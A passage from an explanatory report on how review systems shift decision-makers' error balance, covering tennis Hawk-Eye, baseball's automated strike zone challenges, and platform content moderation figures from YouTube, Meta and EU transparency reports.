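| Out, within 20 mm of the line | "In" | +8.6 | −0.1 to +16.3 |
| In, within 20 mm of the line | "Out" | −4.1 | −11.4 to +4.0 |
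| In, 20 to 40 mm from the line | "Out" | −7.7 | −13.6 to −1.3 |

Without review, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25% of the balls in the top row, so a rise of 8.6 points is large. Neither of the first two changes is statistically significant on its own. The evidence for a shift comes from comparing the two sides of the line. The top row's change exceeds the average of the other two by 14.5 points, which is significant (p = 0.034).

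Tournaments didn't adopt review at random, and nearly all of those without it were played earlier. When the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the contrast shrank to 10.2 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). A leading official told them that training, assessment and the instructions to line judges hadn't substantially changed. The threshold probably moved, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

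The raw counts for all balls within 100 mm of the line show the same pattern. If an "out" call is treated as a rejection, c rose from −0.06 to +0.04 and d′ from 2.2 to 2.3. These changes are small, but the number of wrong "in" calls per wrong "out" call rose from 0.68 to 0.99.

### Why overturning an "out" call causes more trouble

If officials call a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the challenger wins the point. But if they call a ball out and Hawk-Eye shows that it was in, their call has already stopped a rally that should have continued, and the players can't resume it from where it stopped. The chair umpire has to decide whether the call hindered play, and then either award the point or replay it. Players can dispute that ruling too, in front of a crowd that has just seen the mistake on a large screen.

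Almog and colleagues think officials lean towards "in" to avoid this situation. Their study can't rule out other explanations, but two obvious ones don't fit the data well. Officials who only wanted to avoid being overruled should have shifted towards "out", because review corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and only 22% of wrong "out" calls. Learning from corrections doesn't easily explain the shift either, because review corrected more wrong "in" calls (297) than wrong "out" calls (192).

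During a match, officials became more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, and less likely after it reversed an "in" call. The shift was about 9 percentage points larger for each reversed "out" call than for each reversed "in" call. This supports the idea that officials found reversed "out" calls worse, although a more flexible version of the test showed no significant difference.

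### The reported 8% improvement

In April 2024, Kellogg Insight reported that umpires' "overall mistake rate dropped by 8 percent" after Hawk-Eye review arrived. The current version of the study doesn't establish that drop. Among balls within 100 mm of the line, it estimates that the initial error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points from about 14%, a relative drop of roughly 8%, but the change isn't statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of about half a point.

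This is still useful evidence against the common worry that officials would take less care because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes. They may even have taken more care over shots other than serves, where the error rate for balls landing within 100 mm of the line fell by 2.3 percentage points, a borderline result. On serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. Extra care may help less on serves because they are faster, averaging 150 km/h against 83 km/h for other shots.

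All these figures describe officials' first calls. The final decisions improved much more, because Hawk-Eye corrected some of the mistakes. Within 100 mm of the line, 13.9% of first calls were wrong without review and 12.5% with review, and challenges then lowered the error rate to 9.0%.

### What the shift does to the value of review

A tennis organisation deciding whether to pay for Hawk-Eye review might forecast how many of its officials' existing mistakes it would correct. Almog and colleagues compare this forecast with a calculation using the calls officials made after review was introduced. Both assume review corrects 33.8% of wrong "in" calls and 21.6% of wrong "out" calls.

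| Errors left per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.88 |
| Forecast: review applied to officials' old calls | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |
| Review applied to officials' new calls | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

The forecast was for 3.68 fewer errors per 100 calls, but the reduction calculated from the new calls is 4.86. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and correcting them has no drawbacks, the benefit of review is about 32% larger than forecast.

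The tipping point mentioned earlier follows from the last two rows. Because officials changed their behaviour, there are 0.39 more wrong "in" calls per 100 than forecast, and 1.57 fewer wrong "out" calls. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times (1.57/0.39) as harmful as a wrong "out" call, the forecast overstates the value of review, even though fewer errors remain than forecast.

The researchers illustrate this with a price of $50,000 per court per week, the upper end of what Hawk-Eye reportedly cost at the time. They assume 625 close calls a week, so review costs $80 per call. Based on the forecast, review pays for itself if each error costs at least $2,174, but with officials' new calls the break-even cost is only $1,645. If an "in" error costs ten times as much as an "out" error, the break-even cost of an "out" error is $386 based on the forecast but $435 with the new calls.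 An organisation that valued an "in" error at $4,000 and an "out" error at $400 would therefore buy the system based on the forecast and lose money.

Assuming that corrections cost nothing is optimistic in tennis, where overturning an "out" call can mean replaying the point. If a correction costs as much as the error itself, the only benefit comes from officials making fewer errors, and an error would have to cost $5,650 to justify the price of the technology.

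The 32% figure is also fragile, because it uses raw error rates and depends on the drop in officials' total errors, which may be due to chance. If wrong "out" calls had fallen only by as much as wrong "in" calls rose, review would be worth only about 2% more than the forecast. The conclusion would then reverse once an "in" error was about 1.2 times as bad as an "out" error.

### Baseball's challenge system

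In baseball, when a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through an imaginary box called the strike zone and a "ball" if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. Calling a strike on a pitch that missed the zone counts here as a wrongful approval, like calling a tennis ball in when it was out, and calling a "ball" on a pitch that was in the zone counts as a wrongful rejection.

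Major League Baseball introduced the Automated Ball-Strike challenge system for the 2026 season. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and the system then uses cameras to decide it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system confirms the umpire's call.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026 and 8,447 challenges from 2026, 53.6% of which succeeded. Over the full season, 54% of 10,557 challenges succeeded, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Players challenge only about 5% of the calls they could, so the success rate is not the umpires' overall error rate.

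For pitches within three inches of an edge of the zone, Lee and colleagues estimated where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes and how sharply they switched. These two measures correspond roughly to c and d′. Because both had been changing for years, the researchers compared 2026 with a projection of the trend from 2015 to 2025. The boundary moved inwards, towards the automated zone, by more than projected on every edge except the top. Its sharpness was close to the projection.

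The effect on errors was lopsided. The table compares three of the six types of pitch studied with their 2015–2025 averages.

| Type of pitch | Pitches outside the zone called strikes | Pitches inside the zone called balls |
|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% → 25.0% | 15.3% → 15.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5% → 29.2% | 14.3% → 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% → 20.2% | 13.3% → 18.1% |

Wrongful approvals fell by between 33% and 51% for all six pitch types. Wrongful rejections changed little except on changeups, where they rose by 36%. Umpires' calls had also become sharper over the years, which probably offset most of the increase in wrongful rejections expected from moving the boundary inwards.

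Copying the automated zone doesn't fully explain the shift. Umpires have long called more strikes when the batter has three balls and no strikes, and fewer when the batter has two strikes and no balls. In 2026, the zone they called shrank in both situations. That brought the larger zone, used with three balls and no strikes, closer to the automated one, but it may have moved the smaller zone further away.

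### A new zone arrived with the challenges

The league changed the definition of a strike in the same season that it introduced challenges. The old rulebook zone was a three-dimensional box whose top and bottom depended on the batter's stance. The new one is a flat rectangle at the middle of home plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) quotes a league official who said it is "slightly smaller than the current called zone". Umpires who followed the new definition would therefore have called fewer strikes even without challenges.

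Lee and colleagues measured every season against the 2026 zone and adjusted their boundary estimates for differences between the official zones. But the new zone and the challenges took effect for every umpire at the same time, and the researchers acknowledge that either or both could explain the change. The error rates in the table are also based on the 2026 zone, so a strike counted as an error in the 2018 data may have been correct under the 2018 rules. *Automated Balls and Strikes* explains that the rating site Umpire Scorecards applies the new zone only from 2026 and keeps its old method for earlier seasons. The site's accuracy figures from before 2026 therefore aren't comparable with its later ones.

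The league had also tightened its grading of umpires a year earlier, in 2025. CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires, leading to fewer called strikes* reports that the margin for error around the edge of the zone shrank from 2 inches to 0.75 inches, and that umpires called fewer strikes on the edges in the first month of that season, before anyone could challenge their calls. Lee and colleagues' trend includes only one season under the new grading, so it may not fully account for the stricter grading.

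The old margin may also have favoured one kind of error. CBS Sports describes it as applying both inside and outside the zone, but FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2* describes it as two inches on the outside. If FanGraphs is right, the old grading excused wrongful approvals but not wrongful rejections, and removing the margin would by itself have encouraged umpires to call fewer strikes.

Comparisons within the 2026 season avoid these problems, since the zone and the grading stayed the same. After the system changed a "ball" to a strike, umpires called more strikes near that edge for the rest of the game than after a challenge that upheld a "ball". After it changed a strike to a "ball", they seemed to call fewer, but this could have been chance. Neither effect was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, although a small one could have been missed. Almog and colleagues cite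 another 2026 study, by Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, which found that umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when one side's challenges put more pressure on them than the other's.

Fielding teams want strikes, so they challenge wrongful rejections, while batting teams challenge wrongful approvals. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, fielding teams challenged between 31% and 65% of the time, and batting teams between 19% and 30%. An umpire trying to avoid being overturned would therefore move the old, wide boundary inwards but stop a little outside the automated zone. The 2026 figures are consistent with this, since umpires still made wrongful approvals at a higher rate than wrongful rejections on all six types of pitch. But the same pattern could appear if umpires hadn't finished adjusting to the new zone.

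### Baseball's right answer is partly a choice

Unlike a tennis line, the strike zone isn't marked on the field, and the league spent seven years deciding what zone its system should enforce. Wang and colleagues found that the league tried setting the top of the zone anywhere from 51% to 56% of the batter's height, partly to see which setting would produce more action for fans. Shrinking the zone reduced strikeouts but increased walks. The league also gave up the three-dimensional zone because it made strikes of some curveballs that umpires had always called balls.

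*Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026) reports that the system in South Korea's league sends every call to the umpire through an earpiece and allows no challenges. Its strike zone is about 2 cm wider on each side than the American one, and for a batter 180 cm tall, the top is about 4 cm higher. A high pitch could therefore be a strike in Seoul and a ball in New York even if both systems worked perfectly. Cameras can measure errors against either zone, but they can't show which zone is right.

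### How far this applies to advice

Tools that advise people before they decide can also change the personal consequences of a mistake, as the theory of changed blame proposes. The Kentucky judges became more lenient after a new recommendation, even though the risk scores stayed the same. The sports studies make it more plausible that such consequences affect decisions, because the officials had no advice about the ball they were judging. For the same reason, these studies can't measure how strongly people follow a wrong recommendation, or how much less carefully people look when a tool raises no alarm. In hospitals and courts, those effects could easily outweigh any effect of blame.

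The direction of the shift also varies by setting. Tennis officials moved towards approval and baseball umpires towards rejection. In another workplace, it would depend on which error the review made worse for the decision-maker. Almog told Kellogg Insight that a judge whom an algorithm could overrule for releasing someone too dangerous "might be biased to release fewer people".

Hawk-Eye is nearly always right, and the whole stadium sees its call within moments. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best where the reviewing tool is similarly accurate, because people can blame a less reliable tool for the disagreement. Radiologists usually learn of missed cancers far too late to adjust as quickly as officials did in both sports. The tennis study also can't show whether officials were responding to a machine in particular or would have reacted the same way to any equally fast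 and accurate reviewer.

The nearest medical parallel is the safety net in Germany's PRAIM study, which privately prompted radiologists to reconsider approvals but never recalls. Radiologists who disliked the alerts might recall more women at first reading, while those who came to depend on them might recall fewer. Researchers could test this by comparing first verdicts made with the alerts on and with them off.

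## Platform reports on wrongful removals and missed violations

Unlike a tennis line call, a moderation decision can't be checked with cameras or any other instrument. The platform writes the rules, its software and reviewers apply them, and its own staff usually decide afterwards which removals were mistakes. Most of the public evidence on moderation errors therefore comes from the platforms themselves.

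### How a removal threshold works

Software makes most of the removal decisions on Facebook. In the European Union, it accounted for 19.3 million of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Some of this software matches posts against content Meta has already judged to break its rules. Other software uses AI to assess new posts, and then usually leaves them up, shows them to fewer people or removes them. The AI also picks out posts for people to review.

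The company has to decide how confident the AI must be before it removes a post. Suppose that 4,000 posts on a small platform break the rules, and the company is choosing between three thresholds:

| Confidence needed for removal | Posts removed | Permitted posts removed (wrongful rejections) | Rule-breaking posts left up (wrongful approvals) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,000 | 450 | 1,450 | 85% |
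| 80% | 2,000 | 150 | 2,150 | 92.5% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 30 | 3,030 | 97% |

Raising the threshold from 60% to 80% prevents 300 wrongful removals but adds 700 missed violations. By the cost rule, a 60% threshold suits a company that considers a wrongful removal 1.5 times as bad as a missed violation, and an 80% threshold suits one that considers it four times as bad. Precision, the share of removals that were right, rises from 85% to 92.5%, so a company that published only that figure would seem to have improved, even though the AI is no better at telling permitted posts from violations.

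A company can get a similar effect without changing the AI's threshold by requiring a second review before it removes a post, or by waiting until a user reports the post. Either way, the company removes a post only if the AI and a second reviewer or a user both flag it, as under the "both" rule described earlier.

### YouTube in 2020

YouTube normally used software to find suspicious videos and people to check them. Each quarter, its reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged. When the pandemic sent many reviewers home in early 2020, YouTube let the software remove videos without a human check, accepting that more permitted videos would be removed. As the company explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have left more violations up.

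| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

The removal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the appeal and reinstatement counts come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives 6.1 million removals for the first quarter, but YouTube said removals had more than doubled, which fits TheWrap's lower figure.

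Users appealed about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. Wrongful removals almost certainly increased, though the size of the increase is unclear. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals in the second quarter. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total number of wrongful removals would be about 5.7 million. Creators had less reason to appeal because YouTube stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for most videos removed without human review.

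YouTube knowingly accepted the most errors in violent extremism and child safety, where it considered missed violations most dangerous, and removals in those areas more than tripled. But it gave no estimate of how many rule-breaking videos the policy caught that reviewers would have missed or reached too late, so the benefit of the extra removals is unknown. By September it was planning to bring back more human review, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020).

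### Meta raises its threshold

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved in the opposite direction in January 2025. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, its chief executive, Zuckerberg (2025), announced that its filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing anything. The filters would also look only for illegal content and serious violations, and Meta would wait for user reports before acting on less serious ones. He called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts. In the same announcement, he said that Meta would drop some of its restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender.

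The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, was encouraged by Meta's admission that automated flagging caused many mistakes. But it soon objected that Meta was loosening its rules selectively, in ways that particularly allowed more anti-LGBTQ+ speech.

Meta published its first results in May. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. Meta said it had since halved its mistakes in the United States. It had switched off automated systems that made too many errors, given others more information to work with, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that Meta had cut US mistakes by more than 75% "on a weekly basis".

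Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) points out that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the first of these figures. If it counted mistakes, the number could have halved just because Meta removed half as much, even if Meta became no better at choosing what to remove. Engadget reports that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million to 366 million in a single quarter, and that removals for hateful content were the lowest since 2018. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish publication, cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025.

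Precision avoids this problem because it measures mistakes relative to the number of removals. Meta first published global precision figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which gave more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave about 91% for Facebook and about 92% for Instagram by the end of June 2026.

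If the estimate for December 2024 is comparable, the share of Facebook's removals that were wrongful fell from between 10% and 20% to about 9%. That is a reduction of between a tenth and just over half, smaller than the 75% reduction in US mistakes. Meta may have improved more in the United States than elsewhere, or much of the US reduction may have come from removing less. The two estimates may also cover different kinds of removal.

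Meta measures precision by having people re-examine a sample of removed content (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. This should catch careless mistakes by software and reviewers, but not mistakes the labellers share, such as a common misreading of slang. It also doesn't test whether Meta's rules are reasonable.

### Violent content on Facebook

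Meta estimates missed violations using prevalence, the share of content views that fall on rule-breaking content. It reported little change in prevalence for most kinds of violation after January 2025. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook, which rose from 6 or 7 views in every 10,000 to 20 or 21.

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
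|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Increased again | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for reviewers, which affected how they labelled samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
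| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's explanations are all plausible. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), published before the policy change, also attributed a rise in the measured prevalence of violent content to better-trained labellers. The 2026 increase was about the same size on Instagram, at 0.05 percentage points, which is what one would expect if violent events in the news were causing it.

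The changes to enforcement clearly mattered too. Meta said that its efforts to reduce mistakes contributed to the first increase and caused the second. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a fall in prevalence of about 0.04 percentage points in late 2025, after the company adjusted its detection technology. This suggests a change of settings can move prevalence by more than the whole increase in early 2025. But Meta hasn't published separate estimates of the effects of enforcement, events and measurement, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the threefold rise comes from the higher threshold.

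The trade publication Social Media Today argues that Meta is letting through harmful content that its systems could detect, and presenting the result as a success because it restricts fewer people. Zuckerberg had announced this trade-off, but Meta put much more emphasis on the fall in mistakes in its later summaries.

The digital rights group SMEX (2025) also argues that mistakes fell because Meta was looking for fewer violations, which fits the fall in removals. It says prevalence figures from before and after January 2025 aren't comparable either, because Meta relaxed its rules and so counts fewer posts as violations. This is a serious problem for hateful content, where Meta rewrote the rules.

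Meta estimates prevalence by having reviewers label samples of content, so a post can count as a violation even if no filter detected it. A weaker filter should therefore raise measured prevalence, as seems to have happened with violent content. SMEX goes too far in suggesting that prevalence will look low because the filters detect less.

### When both errors may have fallen

A higher threshold for removal reduces wrongful removals but misses more violations, while better AI can reduce both errors. Meta reports that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026 because it used large language models "to close enforcement gaps". Facebook's overall precision did not fall over roughly the same period. If Meta had just lowered its threshold for nudity, it would have caught more violations but also made more wrongful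 removals, and precision should have fallen.

But a large drop in precision for one type of content may change overall precision only slightly. In the EU figures for early 2025, nudity made up about 12% of the ordinary posts that Facebook removed. If the precision of nudity removals had dropped by ten percentage points, Facebook's overall precision would have dropped by about one point.

An early test described in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) is more direct because it covers both errors in one policy area. New AI systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much rule-breaking content as people did and lowered "the rate of mistakes" by over 60%. If that rate means the share of removals that were wrong, both errors would have fallen, though wrongful removals would have fallen by only about 20%, because twice the removals at 40% of the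 error rate produces 80% as many mistakes.

Meta also uses language models in a way that favours approval. Since early 2025, the models have taken some posts out of the queue for human review when they assigned high confidence that the posts broke no rules. This is triage, like the use of AI to clear low-risk mammograms. It also gives reviewers more time for suspicious posts, so it could still reduce missed violations overall.

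### Why precision and prevalence don't give an error balance

Facebook's 91% precision and its 0.20% prevalence of violent content can't be used to calculate how many violations Meta misses for each permitted post it removes.

The most basic difficulty is that platforms measure precision by posts and prevalence by views. Suppose a platform removes a million posts with 91% precision, and 0.2% of its billion views fall on violations. It has wrongly removed 90,000 posts, and people have seen violations two million times. If a typical violation gets ten views, those views came from 200,000 posts, or about two violations for each wrongful removal. At 1,000 views per violation, they came from only 2,000 posts, or one for every 45 wrongful removals.

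The Taiwan FactCheck Center reports that 44% of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020 had no views, and more than 70% had fewer than ten. Removing a video that nobody has watched counts as much towards precision as removing one that millions have watched, but it doesn't change the number of views already recorded.

Prevalence also measures more than wrongful approvals. If a thousand people see a violent video before Meta removes it, those views count even though Meta eventually made the right decision. Prevalence can therefore rise without any change in the threshold if removals are slower, more people post violent videos, or Facebook's feed shows those videos to more people.

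The figures also cover different content, since Meta reports precision for all its policies together and prevalence for each policy separately. In the EU in early 2025, Facebook removed 26,177 ordinary posts as violent or graphic, about one in every 900 removals. If all of those removals had been wrong, overall precision would have been only about 0.1 percentage points lower than if they had all been right. So Facebook's overall precision of 91% is compatible with almost any rate of wrongful removals for violent content.

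Rule changes affect both measures. If Meta permits a kind of post that it used to ban, views of those posts stop counting towards prevalence, and removing them becomes a mistake. At YouTube, a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised the Violative View Rate, YouTube's equivalent of prevalence, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

Even when the rules stay the same, a change in how reviewers label content can shift measured prevalence by more than the effects people want to measure. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the increase to new training and workflows for reviewers. That apparent increase of about a half is larger than the fall of nearly a third that Meta credits to language models on Facebook.

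Meta announced in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence. It said the change would show up in its next reports, which contain the mid-2026 figures. Some of the fall in nudity and some of the rise in violent content could therefore come from the new method.

If Meta removes content with one language model and labels its samples with a similar one, both may miss the same violations. The first model would leave a post up, the second would label it as permitted, and the mistake would go unrecorded. People who check a sample of the labels could find such errors, but only if they judge the posts without relying on the model's answer.

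### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish figures that come closer to showing the balance between wrongful removals and missed violations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires them to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of violations that the system catches. Platforms must also estimate how much users are exposed to violations, for example as a share of views.

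In early 2026, the largest platforms published their first reports in the new format, covering July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures for eight of these platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

Because precision and recall both count decisions, they can be combined. Suppose Facebook's systems correctly remove 100 posts. At a precision of 96%, they also wrongly remove about four. At a recall of 52%, those 100 posts are just over half of all the violations, so the systems miss about 92. That makes about 22 missed violations for each wrongful removal. The same calculation for the other platforms gives:

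| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Missed violations per wrongful removal | Violations as a share of cases assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 22 | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 12 | About 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 1.8 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 0.8 | No possible value |
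| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 2.7 | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 | About 75% |
| YouTube (users' videos) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 4,200 | About 1% |

The last column shows why it is unsafe to compare Facebook's apparent miss rate of nearly half of all violations with TikTok's 6%. Accuracy, unlike precision and recall, also counts the permitted posts that a system correctly leaves alone, so the three figures together imply what share of the assessed posts broke the rules.

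For TikTok that share is about 96%. The share among ordinary videos can't be nearly that high, so TikTok must have assessed its software mainly on videos already flagged as suspicious. A high recall on such videos shows little about violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's figures imply a share of 1% or less, which is much closer to what ordinary content would look like. Its recall of 52% may therefore be more informative, even though it makes Facebook look worse.

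Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. With 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy would have to be at least about 90%, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged results from several systems. YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its software missed 998 of every 1,000 violations, which is hard to believe because YouTube reported about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative. Its recall for advertisements, which it reported separately, was 99.96%. YouTube may have defined automated decisions much more narrowly for users' videos than for advertisements.

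Platforms must explain their methods under the regulation, but they don't all have to assess the same kind of sample. The largest platforms must also give separate figures for each official EU language, because software may work much better in German than in Maltese. But Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

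Even the volume of moderation decisions is uncertain, although the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) said when the reports came out that people could now easily compare it across platforms. Platforms must also record each decision in a public database, and the two sets of records often disagree. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported 29.95 million own-initiative actions against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database contained only 170,000.

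Repeated reports from one platform may be more useful than comparisons between platforms. If Facebook calculates recall and precision the same way each time, and recall falls while precision rises, it has probably raised its threshold. The first reports came too late to show whether this happened in January 2025, because they contain no earlier recall figure calculated in the same way.

These error rates matter more as people review fewer decisions. In the first half of 2026, automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's roughly 104 million removals in the EU without human review, according to Drecksler (2026). TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

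### What appeals reveal

Appeals provide evidence that doesn't depend on a platform's choice of sample. The European Commission reports that EU users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies outside the courts. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies handled more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

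Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so appealed decisions are probably wrong more often than others. The few who go on to an independent body have usually put in even more effort. But many people with a good case never appeal, so the number of successful appeals understates the number of mistakes. For YouTube in 2020, counting only successful appeals gives 161,000 wrongful removals, while applying the appeal success rate to all removals gives 5.7 million.

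The number of appeals also depends on how easy it is to appeal. A platform could reduce appeals by making the form harder to find, without reducing wrongful removals. EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that in October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively.

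Meta reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts in early 2025, after it raised its thresholds. This fits its claim to have made fewer mistakes, but it was also removing less, so there was less to appeal. The number of restored posts is also an imperfect measure of mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company sometimes restores a post because circumstances have changed, and sometimes corrects a mistake that it found without an appeal.

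The largest gap in this evidence concerns wrongful approvals. Someone whose post is removed has a reason to complain, but people who see a harmful post may scroll past it, and its author won't report it. The Digital Services Act partly corrects this. People who report illegal content can appeal if the platform decides not to act, and platforms must list those appeals and their outcomes separately in the new reports. These appeals cover only violations that someone reported and then pursued.

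## What organisations measure and whether a shift would show

The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms publish error rates for their moderation software, but not for the software and human reviewers together. There is even less public evidence from hospitals, lenders and courts. No survey or audit seems to have established how many organisations track both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections once a tool is in use.

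The few known cases suggest that organisations notice a sudden change in a figure they already track. A British screening programme saw its recall rate triple after an equipment upgrade, and when a Chinese lender's growth suffered, it realised that its AI was refusing too many applicants. Slower changes can go unnoticed for years, as the extra recalls from computer-aided detection did in the United States.

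Researchers also often don't measure the two errors separately. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, found that the usual measure is the overall accuracy of the person and the AI together. It cites only four studies that used false positive rates and three that used false negative rates. Even Jabbour and colleagues, who analysed both errors in their deferral experiment, had registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome.

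Medical studies do better because sensitivity and specificity are standard measures in medicine. But *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* had full counts of right and wrong decisions for only 23 of its 34 studies. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung nodule detection, could pool sensitivity from only three studies because the others hadn't published enough raw data.

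### Figures that can hide a shift

Overall accuracy can stay the same while one error becomes less common and the other more common. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, a review, describes an experiment by Devlin and colleagues in which 23 dentists read 24 dental X-rays, some with AI prompts and some without. Without AI, sensitivity was 44.3% and specificity was 96.3%. With AI, they were 75.8% and 85.4%. By the usual formulas, d′ (the ability to distinguish decay from its absence) rose only from 1.6 to 1.8, but c (reluctance to report decay) fell from 0.97 to 0.18, so the prompts mostly made dentists more willing to report decay.

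Whether accuracy would reveal this depends on how common decay is. Suppose the dentists judged 1,000 tooth surfaces, 257 of them decayed:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decay missed (wrongful approvals) | 143 | 62 |
| Sound surfaces reported as decayed (wrongful rejections) | 27 | 108 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 83% |

AI assistance can also reduce false positives without reducing missed cases. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a bowel obstruction on children's X-rays. With AI, their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0%, mostly because the radiologist with the lowest specificity improved. Their sensitivity stayed at about 48%, although the AI alone caught 82% of cases.

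A simple average of these two studies would suggest that AI raises sensitivity by about 15 points and specificity by 2.5, a pattern that appeared in neither. Larger reviews can have the same problem. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of people working with AI, converts speed, accuracy and creative quality to a common scale, but cautions that this doesn't make the gains equivalent for practical decisions.

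Agreement with the tool is easier to measure than accuracy, because nobody has to find out the right answer. But it doesn't show whether staff are clearing cases the tool flagged or stopping cases it didn't. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 cases and staff override it 50 times, so they agree with it 95% of the time. If every override clears a flagged case, the organisation stops 50 cases. If every override stops an unflagged case, it stops 150. The override rate, 5% in both cases, has the same flaw. Counting overrides separately in each direction would show the difference, but not how many were right.

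In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) looked for experiments that measured whether people were right to follow an AI's advice, and only 22 of their 729 search results qualified. These experiments commonly measure over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Both are more informative than how often people agree with the AI, but each combines wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. Over-reliance, for example, includes wrongful approvals from accepting false all-clears and wrongful rejections from accepting false alarms.

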